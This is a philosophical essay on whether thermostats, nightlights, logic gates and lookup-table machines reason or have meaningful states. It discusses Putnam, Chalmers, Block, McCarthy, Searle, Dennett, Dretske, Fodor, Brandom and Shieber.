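On this view, evolution fixes the light-sensing system's function by having kept the system for what it contributes to feeding or dispersal. Fresco and colleagues accept an unwelcome consequence of this proposal. If half the plankton move to a new environment, where the part of the animal that used the AND no longer responds to it, the system stops computing AND even though nothing inside it has changed. They hold that there is no actual computation outside a functional context. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the opposite position, that neither a system's environment nor its role in a larger system affects what it computes, but grants that most philosophers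 in the debate disagree.

Purpose gives a sensible answer for the motion nightlight. People buy one to see where they are walking at night, so the result that matters is that the lamp is on, and the condition for that is an AND. But the purpose belongs to the buyers and makers. If the same parts fell together by accident in a scrapyard, the circuit would behave identically and have no purpose.

So the relabelling argument shows that a two-input gate is an AND gate only in a particular setting. It doesn't show that the gate isn't an AND gate, just as a key that opens a door only because the lock fits it still opens the door. To show that the gate draws no conclusion, a critic also needs the premise that a reasoner's rule must be its own, whatever its setting. The locust example suggests that this premise will be hard to defend without an account of where meaning comes from.

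### The rock and the wall

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object open to outside influences implements every finite state machine, which is a much stronger claim than that one gate can count as two different gates. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's proof and then attacks it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Radiation from outside keeps changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes and call all the states the rock passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second s2, and so on up to s7. If we count s1, s3, s5 and s7 as state A, and s2, s4 and s6 as state B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as would a machine that only alternates between two states. A different grouping would match the rock to a different machine.

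John Searle similarly claimed that his wall could be interpreted as running the word-processing program WordStar. If Putnam and Searle are right, the broad argument has a serious problem, because a rock would then follow every logical rule, and line 2 would be true of everything and therefore uninformative.

Chalmers replies that an object must do more than match one run of a machine. If it were in a state labelled A, it would have to go into a state labelled B, however it had reached A. The rock fails because slightly different weather might have put it into some other state. It also fails because a machine's transition rule covers steps that a particular run never uses, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those steps.

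Given readings of 20, 18, 20, 22 and 20, the thermostat is idle, heating, heating, idle and idle. Someone could label a rock's states over five minutes to match this sequence. But if the second reading had been 20, the thermostat would have stayed idle, while the rock would still have entered the state labelled "heating". Putnam's claim about rocks covered only machines without inputs. For machines with inputs, he claimed only that anything with the right inputs and outputs also has the right states in between.

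Chalmers concedes, and proves, that any object with a clock and a dial implements every state machine that has no inputs, even by his stricter standard. A clock is a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial is a part that stays where it is put. Many rocks probably qualify, since a scratch can serve as a dial. Adding inputs only partly solves this problem. Suppose a machine checks whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. A device that always outputs 0 without checking anything would count as implementing that machine if it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

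Chalmers addresses this by considering machines whose states consist of several independent parts, each in its own region of the object and each changing in a way that depends on the others. Jevons's logic piano, with its sixteen separately moving combinations, is such a machine. An object could still fake one by having every part record the state of every other part, but with three parts the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers thinks this growth rules out any fake that could physically exist, though he would like a definition that also excluded the giant fakes.

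Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a machine's run, meaning the states the machine actually goes through. Chalmers can accept this but deny that a trace is enough. They disagree about whether steps that never happen can matter. Suppose the thermostat's switch-off wire snaps on a day when the house never gets above 21 degrees. Everything else that day happens just as it would have, so it may seem strange that the break could change what the thermostat was doing.

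The unused steps do seem to matter to whether a circuit is reasoning. A pupil who answers "yes" to every question will sometimes be right without having worked anything out. We can tell because she would have answered "yes" even if the correct answer had been "no".

Chalmers's test doesn't distinguish AND from OR, however, because Block's gate would respond correctly to every possible pair of inputs under either labelling. Chalmers accepts that people may choose among the descriptions that fit an object, but holds that whether a description fits is objective. Block similarly replies to Searle that what a device computes is partly up to us, but that no choice of labels will turn a rock into an exclusive-OR gate.

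### From gates to adders and back

Something made of gates might reason even if a single gate doesn't. Block uses a half-adder, a circuit of two gates that adds two binary digits, to show how a circuit gains abilities that its parts lack. Both digits go to an exclusive-OR gate, which produces the right-hand digit of the answer, and to an AND gate, which produces the left-hand one.

| Digits to add | AND gate | Exclusive-OR gate | Answer in binary |
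|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 (zero) |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 (one) |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 (one) |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 (two) |

An adder for larger numbers can in turn be part of a multiplier. To multiply 3 by 2, the multiplier starts its answer at 0, adds 3, lowers the 2 to 1, adds 3 again, lowers the 1 to 0, and stops with 6. It only needs to add, subtract one, set a store to zero and check whether a store holds zero.

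Many cognitive scientists hope to explain intelligence by breaking an intelligent ability down into less intelligent ones, and those into simpler ones still, until they reach parts that are completely mechanical. Block calls these parts primitive processors. A cognitive scientist can say what a primitive processor does, but how it does it is a question for another science. In an ordinary computer, the primitive processors are the gates, and how they work is a question for electronics.

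A logic gate can be built without electronics. Block describes an AND gate made from a cat and three mice. The cat strains at its leash hard enough to lift a door only when two of the mice are released, not just one, and the open door lets the third mouse reach its cheese. In an adder, this gate would do the same job as a pair of switches and an electromagnet.

A half-adder can add 1 and 1 to make two, although neither of its two gates can do so alone. So we cannot conclude that nothing built of gates reasons just because single gates do not. By the same argument, brains would not reason, since no single neurone does. This doesn't prove that any computer reasons, but it means a critic's objection has to be about the whole computer, not just its parts.

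Relabelling is still possible when gates are combined. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout the half-adder, the AND gate becomes an OR gate and the exclusive-OR gate becomes an equivalence gate. The circuit then gives 1 for 0 and 0, 2 for 0 and 1, and 3 for 1 and 1. It still does arithmetic, adding the two digits and then adding one more.

Conversely, even if computers reason, it does not follow that their gates reason a little. The part of the multiplier that checks for zero does not multiply a little. We break a reasoning system down into parts to explain its reasoning, and we would not have explained it if the smallest parts still reasoned.

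Some properties do carry over from wholes to parts. Block observes that the multiplier's states are about numbers, and so are the states of the adder inside it. But he thinks this changes at the level of the gates, whose states are about numerals. The exclusive-OR gate gives the right final digit only because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 both end in 0 in binary, whereas 1 + 1 is 2 in decimal.

A part can also have far more ability than its job requires. Block remarks that one could build an adder whose gates were people. Each person could reason about politics all day while raising a flag whenever two other flags went up, and the adder would be no better at arithmetic. Someone who wants to credit the motion nightlight with reasoning must therefore base the claim on what its two gates do in the hall, because what larger machines built from the same gates can do is not evidence either way.

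## Whether a thermostat's states mean anything to it

A juror who reasons from "the witness was in Leeds that night" to "the witness was not in Hull" has thoughts about the witness, and those thoughts can be false. If all reasoning is like this, a device needs states that are about something before it can reason at all. Someone who wants to use this against the thermostat can argue as follows:

1. Reasoning starts from premises, and premises are true or false.
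2. So whatever reasons must have representations, which can be right or wrong.
3. A thermostat has no representations.
4. So a thermostat does not reason.

Most of the disagreement is over line 3. The thermostat has a state that occurs when the room is cold, and its owner can read that state as "too cold". But someone can also learn that the room is too cold from a note on the fridge, and nobody thinks the note believes it. The ink has derived meaning, which comes only from how people use it. Those who deny that a thermostat reasons often grant that its states have derived meaning, but say that reasoning needs original meaning, the kind a person's thoughts have without anyone interpreting them.

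### Three beliefs and no reasoning

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) asked when it is legitimate to say that a machine has a belief, and when it is useful. It is legitimate if the claim expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thinks the claim is legitimate for a simple thermostat but hardly useful, because anyone can learn how the device works without attributing beliefs to it. He admits that he insists on the claim partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy.

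McCarthy's thermostat has the same one-degree margin as the one described earlier. He credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with one goal, that the room should be OK. The person describing the thermostat supplies these words, and the device need not contain them or understand the concept of "too cold". McCarthy offers seven rough criteria for judging whether the beliefs are well chosen, and they apply to the whole set of beliefs at once.

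| A good set of beliefs | The thermostat's set |
|---|---|
| includes fairly obvious consequences of some of its members | has "too cold" but not "not too hot" |
| changes sensibly, with new beliefs coming from old ones, from messages or from observation | changes only through observation |
| is as consistent as possible | is consistent, with one belief at a time |
| includes goals that make the behaviour somewhat rational | has one goal, which the commands to the heater serve |
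| includes what the machine asserts, unless it has a reason to lie | needs nothing here, since the device only gives commands |
| sometimes includes beliefs about the machine's own beliefs | has none |
| is as small as the behaviour allows | has three members |

McCarthy adds that the thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. The second omission is curious because whether the heat is on is the only thing this thermostat stores. Its one piece of memory therefore corresponds to no belief, and its three beliefs depend only on the sensor.

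Describing a thermostat as having beliefs becomes more useful when something breaks. When it got too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. He also notes that thermostats differ more in their mechanisms than in their beliefs. A metal strip and a chip measure temperature differently, but the same three beliefs fit both.

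Yet McCarthy writes of this same thermostat, "There is no reasoning". He attributes more to it than most philosophers would, but he doesn't go as far as the broad definition. He doesn't explain the remark, but the reason may be that each belief in the table comes directly from the sensor, never from another belief.

Someone who thinks the thermostat reasons could answer that it goes from "the room is too cold" and "the room should be OK" to a command, which looks like a small piece of practical reasoning. McCarthy also mentions another set of beliefs the thermostat might have, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be. "It is 18" and "it should be 20" together imply that the room is too cold, so on this description the thermostat could be making an inference. He says it is not clear which description is better. If nothing in the device determines that, whether the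 thermostat reasons depends on how somebody chooses to describe it.

McCarthy contrasts the thermostat with "programs designed to reason", which he first proposed in 1959. Such a program stores sentences, makes inferences from them, and does whatever it concludes will advance its goals. A camera might supply it with brightness values for 512 by 512 points in three colours. The program could turn these into a list of regions and then a list of objects, with stored sentences that state what each list represents. New sentences can come from observation, as the thermostat's beliefs do, but they can also come from sentences already in memory, so one belief can produce another, which cannot happen in the thermostat.

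A machine need not have beliefs about inference itself. McCarthy distinguishes using modus ponens from believing it. Believing it would require a language with sentences about sentences, and he thought that many programs of the time could only use it. He also denies that complexity determines whether a machine has beliefs. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to think of anything a car believes, and he suspects the same is true of a computer's hardware without a program.

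### Borrowed meaning

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this "without argument."

Searle argues that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, while those of "that hunk of metal on the wall" could be none of these. This shows that a thermostat's beliefs would be very limited, which McCarthy never denied. Searle also objects that if thermostats, telephones and light switches all have beliefs, then mind is everywhere, and a theory of mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

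McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to credit telephones and light switches with beliefs. He held that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them to it is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with empty sets and sets of one thing, but the system works better when it includes 0 and 1. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he instead compared the thermostat to 1 and a stone to 0.

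Searle's main argument is that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of English instructions for matching some shapes with others. People outside send in questions in Chinese. By following the book, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he knows no Chinese and the shapes mean nothing to him. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. In his view, any meaning its symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

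Unlike the man in the room, a thermostat is connected to its surroundings by a sensor and a heater. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, asks how a thermostat's belief could acquire its content, and reports the computer scientist Drew McDermott's view that symbols denote things through the right kind of causal chains. Searle had already considered putting the man inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's legs. He argued that the man would understand no more than before, because he doesn't know what the symbols are connected to.

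McCarthy agrees with Searle that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but holds that the process the man carries out might, much as Jekyll and Hyde are two characters who share a body. Whoever is right, the Chinese room is an argument about programs, and a thermostat made of a metal strip and a switch doesn't run one. Searle's case against such a thermostat has to rest on his other claim, that we describe our tools as if they had minds because they extend our purposes. For example, people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open without concluding that it understands anything.

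One of McCarthy's own examples helps Searle here. A parent might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". The sensor correctly registers the hot air around it, so the thermostat misrepresents only the temperature of the room. Its state represents the room's temperature only because the owner wants the room to be comfortable. The owner also determines what counts as "too hot". If everyone moved out, the strip would still bend as the temperature changed, but 18 degrees would no longer be too cold for anybody.

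The thermostat's capacity for error, at least, seems to come from the purpose its engineer gave it. But evolution may have given human states their purposes too, as with the light-sensitive plankton. A critic who thinks people are different would have to explain why a purpose from natural selection belongs to its owner while one from an engineer does not.

### Richer connections to the world

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher whose view is close to McCarthy's, thinks that what makes a system a believer is that people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, as predicted, but everyone already knew it would, so crediting it with beliefs adds nothing.

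This makes belief sound like a convenience for people who don't know how a machine works. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning its beliefs, and clever enough Martians might predict people from physics alone. Dennett answers that Martians who saw only the physical movements would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by phone with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. McCarthy's remark that the same beliefs fit many kinds of thermostat is a modest example of such a pattern.

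For the sake of argument, Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he says it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can believe only that some thing A is too F. The same mechanism, connected to different parts, could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change, so its states are about the boiler only because someone attached it to one.

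Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can spot people huddled and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also starts to choose its own fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that it could do. Dennett says that when nobody can think of another place where it would work, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

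McCarthy had compared finding a machine's beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never fit the same message unless it is very short. The simple thermostat is like a very short message, so "too cold", "too empty" and "too slow" all fit its states.

Dennett's improvements give the thermostat more to reason with, and they also give it the ability to reason. Its conclusion about Winnipeg follows from two other beliefs, and he says the extra connections let the device derive its states from one another and use them as premises. If states come to mean something definite partly by serving as premises, a critic can't settle whether the device has representations before asking whether it reasons.

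### Whether meaning does any work

Fred Dretske accepted that a machine's states can mean something, but in *Machines and the Mental*, a 1985 address to American philosophers, he argued that their meaning makes no difference to what the machine does. His example is a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in someone's luggage.

1. Some state of the dog's nervous system occurs when marijuana is present, and in that sense it means that marijuana is present.
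2. This state makes the tail wag.
3. The state would make the tail wag whatever it meant, so its meaning doesn't explain the wagging.
4. When the dog's handler smells marijuana and wags a finger to signal it, the meaning of the handler's inner state does help to explain the movement.
5. To think that marijuana is present, a creature must have a state whose meaning helps to explain what it does.
6. So the handler thinks that marijuana is present, and the dog only detects it.

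Dretske writes of machines and dogs that "it isn't the meaning of the signs that figures in the explanation" of what they do. A thermostat is an example. Its metal strip bends in the cold, and the bending closes a switch. If such strips bent in bright light instead, the bend would indicate light rather than cold, but it would still close the switch.

Beckermann argues against step 4 in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, a 1989 paper in German on understanding meaning as a mark of the mental. If the meaning of a sign by itself caused what people do, someone who shouts "Fire!" at one sign of fire would have to shout it at every sign of fire, including the words for "it's burning" in every language. Nobody does this, because people have to learn what signs mean.

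Dretske could say instead that people respond to a particular kind of sign because of its meaning. Beckermann replies that this would be true only if they would have acted differently had the sign meant something else. Often they wouldn't have, because someone who hasn't heard that a sign's meaning has changed keeps responding in the old way.

Dretske anticipated this kind of objection with the example of a doorbell. The ring means that someone is at the door because the two regularly occur together. Experiencing this pairing changes how a person responds to the ring, so Dretske says that the meaning makes a difference here. But Beckermann imagines a dog, Hasso, who learns to run to the kitchen when a bell rings because his owner rings it whenever there is a full bowl there. Hasso has had the same kind of experience as the person, so by Dretske's test he responds to what the bell means.

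Now suppose the owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell has a new meaning, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen, where he finds no food. Beckermann concludes that people and dogs alike respond to the meaning they associate with a sign, and that the sign's actual meaning has no effect on what they do.

The objection succeeds against the line Dretske drew between people and dogs, but he can still make a weaker claim, that a state's past connection with something can explain why the state now produces the behaviour it does. Three years later, in *Explaining Behavior*, he relied on this claim and made learning central to it. A thermostat's strip works the switch because an engineer knew that strips bend in the cold. The connection between cold and bending therefore explains the switching through the engineer's knowledge, whereas Hasso's own history explains why he runs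 to the kitchen.

Requiring learning doesn't exclude every thermostat, though. The one that adjusts how early it starts heating in the morning also changes because of how long the house has taken to warm up, and nobody chose its 40-minute head start. Dretske would have to accept that this number means something to the thermostat, or else explain why a dog's learning counts and an adjustment by half of yesterday's error doesn't.

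### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

Jerry Fodor thought that minds work by operating on representations, so he needed to explain why his theory did not also apply to simple organisms like paramecia. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he looked at which properties a creature can respond to. Some properties, such as temperature and light intensity, appear in laws of nature. The property of being a crumpled shirt does not, although there are laws about the shirt's mass and its cotton fibres.

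A paramecium, a single-celled animal, can respond to light because a law connects the light with what happens in the cell. A thermostat responds to temperature in the same way. But a person can pick out a crumpled shirt from a pile of ironed ones, and no law connects crumpled shirts with anything. Fodor explained this by saying that people detect lawful properties, such as patterns of light, and infer from these that they are looking at a crumpled shirt. To do that, they need to represent it as one. He therefore thought the mark of a creature with mental representations is that it can respond selectively to properties that no law covers.

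The thermostat doesn't respond to whether the room is too cold for the owner, for the same reason that Hasso doesn't respond to the new meaning of the bell. If the owner comes to prefer 17 degrees and forgets to turn the dial, the heater will still come on below 19. The thermostat's defender therefore can't cite "too cold for the owner" as another property that isn't in any law of nature but that the thermostat responds to.

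Fodor's test has to apply to whole creatures, not single thoughts, because temperature is a lawful property and people can think that a room is cold. Some machines could also pass it. An engineer could connect a camera to a program that sorts crumpled shirts from ironed ones, and Fodor, who took the mind to be a kind of computer, had no general reason to deny that such a machine has representations. The test rules out devices whose sensors are wired straight to their responses, such as the thermostat and both nightlights, because they make no inference between detecting and responding. Someone who thinks that flipping a signal is already an inference will not accept this, so Fodor's test cannot settle the argument with the broad side.

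### Rust, parrots and reasons

Robert Brandom argues in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) that a thing can respond reliably to its surroundings without applying a concept. Iron rusts in wet places and not in dry ones, so in a sense it sorts places into wet and dry. A trained parrot can squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A thermostat responds just as reliably to the cold, but on Brandom's view it doesn't apply a concept either.

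The parrot makes the same sound a person would in the same circumstances, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to say "That's coloured" or as a reason against saying "That's green". For Brandom, having the concept of red means being able to tell what follows from calling a thing red, what would be evidence for it, and what it rules out. A person who says "That's red" also takes on a commitment, which they have to defend or take back if others challenge it. Brandom calls this the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and thinks only those who take part in it have concepts.

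By this standard, the thermostat does no better than the iron. It infers nothing from "too cold", not even "not too hot". An engineer could build in some of those inferences, but nobody could hold the thermostat to a claim or expect it to justify turning on the heater.

The original argument requires a system to have meaningful states before it can reason. Brandom reverses that order by explaining a state's meaning in terms of its part in reasoning. His reversal is a more thorough version of what happened to Dennett's improved thermostat.

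Dogs and babies don't give or ask for reasons either, which is an obvious difficulty for the theory. A dog that hears someone take its lead off the hook and runs to the door seems to expect a walk. A baby who cries when her father puts on his coat seems to know that he is leaving. If, as the theory implies, neither has any concepts, then neither expects or knows anything in the full sense, and the dog in Chrysippus's story did not work out which path to take. Many people would reject the theory rather than accept these conclusions.

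Brandom accepts much of this. He distinguishes sentience, being awake and aware, which people share with cats, from sapience, which concerns reasons. He can also say that babies acquire concepts gradually, as adults treat their first words as claims and teach them what follows. This explains how a child could enter the practice, but it makes the child's first inference depend on other people's conversation. It also groups the dog with the rusting iron, even though the dog can learn that the bell no longer means food.

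Searle denies that thermostats have mental states but finds it natural to credit dogs with them, because we can't otherwise make sense of dogs' behaviour and because dogs are made of similar stuff to ourselves. So philosophers who agree that the thermostat lacks what reasoning needs can disagree completely about the dog. Many different requirements exclude thermostats, so excluding them doesn't show that a requirement is the right one.

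### Meaning without inference

Even if line 3 of the original argument is false and a thermostat does represent the room as too cold, it may still not reason. Someone who sees snow through a window believes that it is snowing, but she need not have inferred this from her other beliefs. She could form many beliefs this way without drawing a conclusion from any of them. McCarthy's thermostat forms all its beliefs without inference. They change because the temperature changes, and each would have been the same if the thermostat had never had the others.

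Unlike a thermostat, Jevons's logic piano gets from "all D is C" and "all C is B" to a list of eight combinations in steps that depend on one another, but D stands for dachshunds only because the operator says so. An engineer could connect the piano's letters to sensors around a house, so that A went with an open window and B with a falling temperature. The piano would then combine its dependent steps with some of the thermostat's connection to the world. A critic who still denied that it reasoned would have to find fault with the way it gets from one state to the next.

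## Whether the inner process matters when the outputs are the same

Two people say that 17 times 24 is 408. One worked it out and the other read it off a card, so only the first reasoned. If reasoning is a way of getting from an input to an output, then knowing which output a system gives for each input isn't enough to tell whether it reasons.

The card is easy to expose, since its owner will be stuck if asked for 17 times 25. A look-up table that stores an answer for every possible input also only retrieves answers, but no question will reveal this.

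### Adding with a table and adding with gates

Suppose two devices can each add any pair of 64-bit numbers, or whole numbers of up to 64 binary digits. Each number has 2^64 possible values, so a device that used a look-up table would need 2^128 rows, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even at a terabit per cubic centimetre, storing the answers alone would take about twenty times the volume of the Earth.

A circuit can do the same job column by column, the way children learn to add. The right-hand column needs only a half-adder, which has two gates. Each of the other 63 columns must also add a carry from the column to its right, which takes five gates: two half-adders and an OR gate. The whole circuit has 2 + 63 × 5 = 317 gates.

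Three columns are enough to show how it adds 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary.

| Column | Digits to add | Carry from the right | Digit of the answer | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 1 and 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| twos | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fours | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An adder circuit and a lookup table can both give 100, binary for four, as the sum of 3 and 1. The circuit works out the answer in a sense that the table doesn't. The left-hand digit of its output depends on a carry from the middle column, which depends on a carry from the right. The table stores 4 in its row for 3 and 1, and that entry would be the same even if every other row were wrong. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce the computing or inferring to a minimum.

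Faults can show whether a device looks up sums in a table or computes them with carries. An error in one row of the table spoils one sum. But if a binary adder's carry out of the third column sticks at 0, every sum that needs that carry comes out 8 too small. With random numbers, this affects an average of 28 sums in every 64. An engineer who noticed the pattern could infer, without opening the device, that it uses carries.

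The computer scientist Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines a person who can't add but is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. With one book, the person looks up a chapter for the first number, a section for the second, and so on until they reach a stored answer, which would require 10^200 entries. The other book is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying. Levesque says that someone following the pamphlet really is adding, even if they don't know the marks are numbers.

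The pamphlet contains a table too, but Levesque argues that the table's size doesn't matter. A hundred-by-hundred table would let the person add two columns at a time, which is just addition in base 100. Even a table of all pairs of ten-digit numbers could supply the steps for adding a list of twenty such numbers. But if the whole task were to add two ten-digit numbers, using that table would be mere look-up. Levesque cares about generality. The pamphlet would work for longer lists and longer numbers with trivial changes, but the enormous book would not.

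Even a procedure that works out its answer relies on steps that only retrieve one. An AND gate has a four-row truth table and no intermediate step like a carry in arithmetic. The plain nightlight's NOT gate has a two-row table. If retrieving a stored answer isn't reasoning, the plain nightlight doesn't seem to reason either. Someone who holds the broad definition can reply that retrieval is reasoning because it follows a rule, but then reading 408 off a card would also count as reasoning.

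### A machine that stores conversations

Block's best-known example handles conversation the way the table handles addition. He designed it as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only finitely many messages can be typed in that time, so programmers could in principle list every possible opening message. They write one sensible reply to each, the one that Block's Aunt Bubbles would give. If asked to explain general relativity, for example, she might tell the judge to ask her nephew, who is a professor. Under each reply, the programmers list everything the judge could type next and write a reply to each of those, continuing until they have a tree of conversations that covers the full hour. During the test, the machine finds the judge's latest message in the tree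 and sends the reply stored below it.

Block's machine would converse as well as Aunt Bubbles. It would have a sensible reply to any question, unlike the pupil who answers "yes" to everything and happens to be right. Block still concludes that it has "the intelligence of a jukebox", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block's 1981 paper on an earlier version of the machine, compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. His games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, rather than merely echoing its programmer's. He says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence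 needs, but admits he can't say much about what that richness is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine's behaviour does differ from a person's in that it can't respond after the hour is up. But a person also stops eventually, and the programmers could prepare for a test of any length.

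Nobody could build such a machine, at least for an hour's conversation. Block roughly estimated that it would have to store 10^1500 strings. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumes 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube whose sides are about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres), would hold enough for 37 seconds of conversation. Making it ten times wider would add 0.6 seconds. The replies also have to arrive in time, which limits how far away the machine can store them and reduces the maximum to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density would hold enough for less than six seconds. Shieber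 concludes that the possibility of a memorising machine is no objection to the Turing test.

Block answered this kind of objection in 1981. He was arguing against the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception refutes a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that Block is right in principle but proposes adding the condition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied to a similar amendment that accepting it means accepting his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

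Block's argument is the stronger one on what reasoning is. Shieber's calculation supports a different conclusion, that anything in our universe that converses well for an hour is doing more than looking up whole conversations. Behaviour can be excellent evidence about a process without being the process. This distinction also applies to machines that can be built. A table for adding two 4-bit numbers has only 256 rows, so an engineer could build both the table and a small adder and compare them.

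### Turning a program into a table

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that the table is obviously unintelligent. He supposes that psychologists have written a program that models Block's aunt and is as intelligent as she is. Software often makes programs run faster by rewriting them into longer versions, for example by replacing an instruction to do something three times with three copies of the instruction. Because the test lasts only an hour, enough rewriting would turn the aunt's program into a tree of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". This tree would be Block's machine, and McDermott estimates that it would have about 10^17,500 nodes. The rewriting never changes what the program does, and McDermott can find no point at which its intelligence would disappear.

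The lack of a single step at which the reasoning disappears is weak evidence that it never does, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. The rewriting software also has to go through the program's steps for each conversation to get the reply it stores at the end of that branch. An engineer could likewise turn the 317-gate adder into a table by running it on all 2^128 pairs and saving the sums, so all the adding would be done before anyone used the table.

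McDermott says much the same about a table that human actors have filled in. He thinks it would only pass on the actors' thoughts, however long the delay. This seems to imply that a table filled in from a program only passes on the program's work. McDermott stresses that the rewriting rules are mindless, unlike the actors. But he assumes that the program they rewrite is not mindless, so he still has to explain why a recording of its replies should count as another thinker.

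### What memory adds and where state machines stop

The 64-bit table and the 317-gate circuit both stop at 64 digits. A much smaller device, made of the five gates for a single column and one stored bit, can add numbers of any length. The digits arrive in pairs, starting from the right, and the device stores each carry until the next pair comes. It is a state machine with two states, carry and no carry, which is no more than the thermostat has. Block's machine, by contrast, has more states than the universe has room for but can run for only an hour.

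Some tasks are impossible for any machine with a finite number of states, such as checking whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. Brackets match in (()) and () but not in ((). Suppose a machine with N states could check brackets nested to any depth by reading them one at a time.

1. Start the machine afresh and give it one opening bracket. Start it again and give it two, and so on up to N + 1.
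2. These are N + 1 different inputs, but the machine has only N states, so at least two of the inputs leave it in the same state. Call them i brackets and j brackets, where i is the smaller number.
3. Now follow each of those two inputs with i closing brackets. The i opening brackets all have partners, but j − i of the j opening brackets do not.
4. The machine was in the same state both times and then received the same input, so it must give the same answer both times. One of those answers is wrong.

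A machine with two states, for instance, can't be in a different state after each of one, two and three opening brackets. The proof works for any number of states, so adding more only lets the machine read more opening brackets before it fails.

A program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting. It adds one for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, rejects the string if the count ever falls below zero, and checks that it ends at zero. But the count has to be stored in memory. Eight bits can count to 255, and 64 bits to about 1.8 × 10^19. An actual computer running the program therefore also fails at some depth, though with 64 bits that limit won't be reached in practice.

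People lose track far sooner, but Block reports the common view in cognitive science that they have an unlimited competence, meaning that they could go on forever with unlimited memory and motivation. The counting program is also unlimited in this sense, because the same procedure can handle deeper brackets if it has more memory. More memory wouldn't help Block's machine until someone wrote more replies to store in it. Block accepts this difference, and observes that we can describe it only by separating a system's way of thinking from its memory, which requires looking at how the system works inside.

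### "Only a fixed mechanical mapping"

Dismissing the nightlight as only a fixed mechanical mapping would mean dismissing every actual computer too. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, and its hardware fixes which state follows which. Installing a new program doesn't change that, since the program arrives as input and alters the state.

A brain may be no different if everything about a mind depends on physical facts (physicalism). *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10^122 bits in any observable process. It also argues that a state machine could in principle give every reply a person would give in a conversation of up to 10^20 bits. This doesn't prove that a brain is a state machine, because a machine can match a person's replies without working like a person, and chance may affect what brains do.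 But chance would hardly help the critic, since a nightlight that ignored its sensor at random would be no closer to reasoning. Learning doesn't help either, because it changes a brain's state but not the laws of physics.

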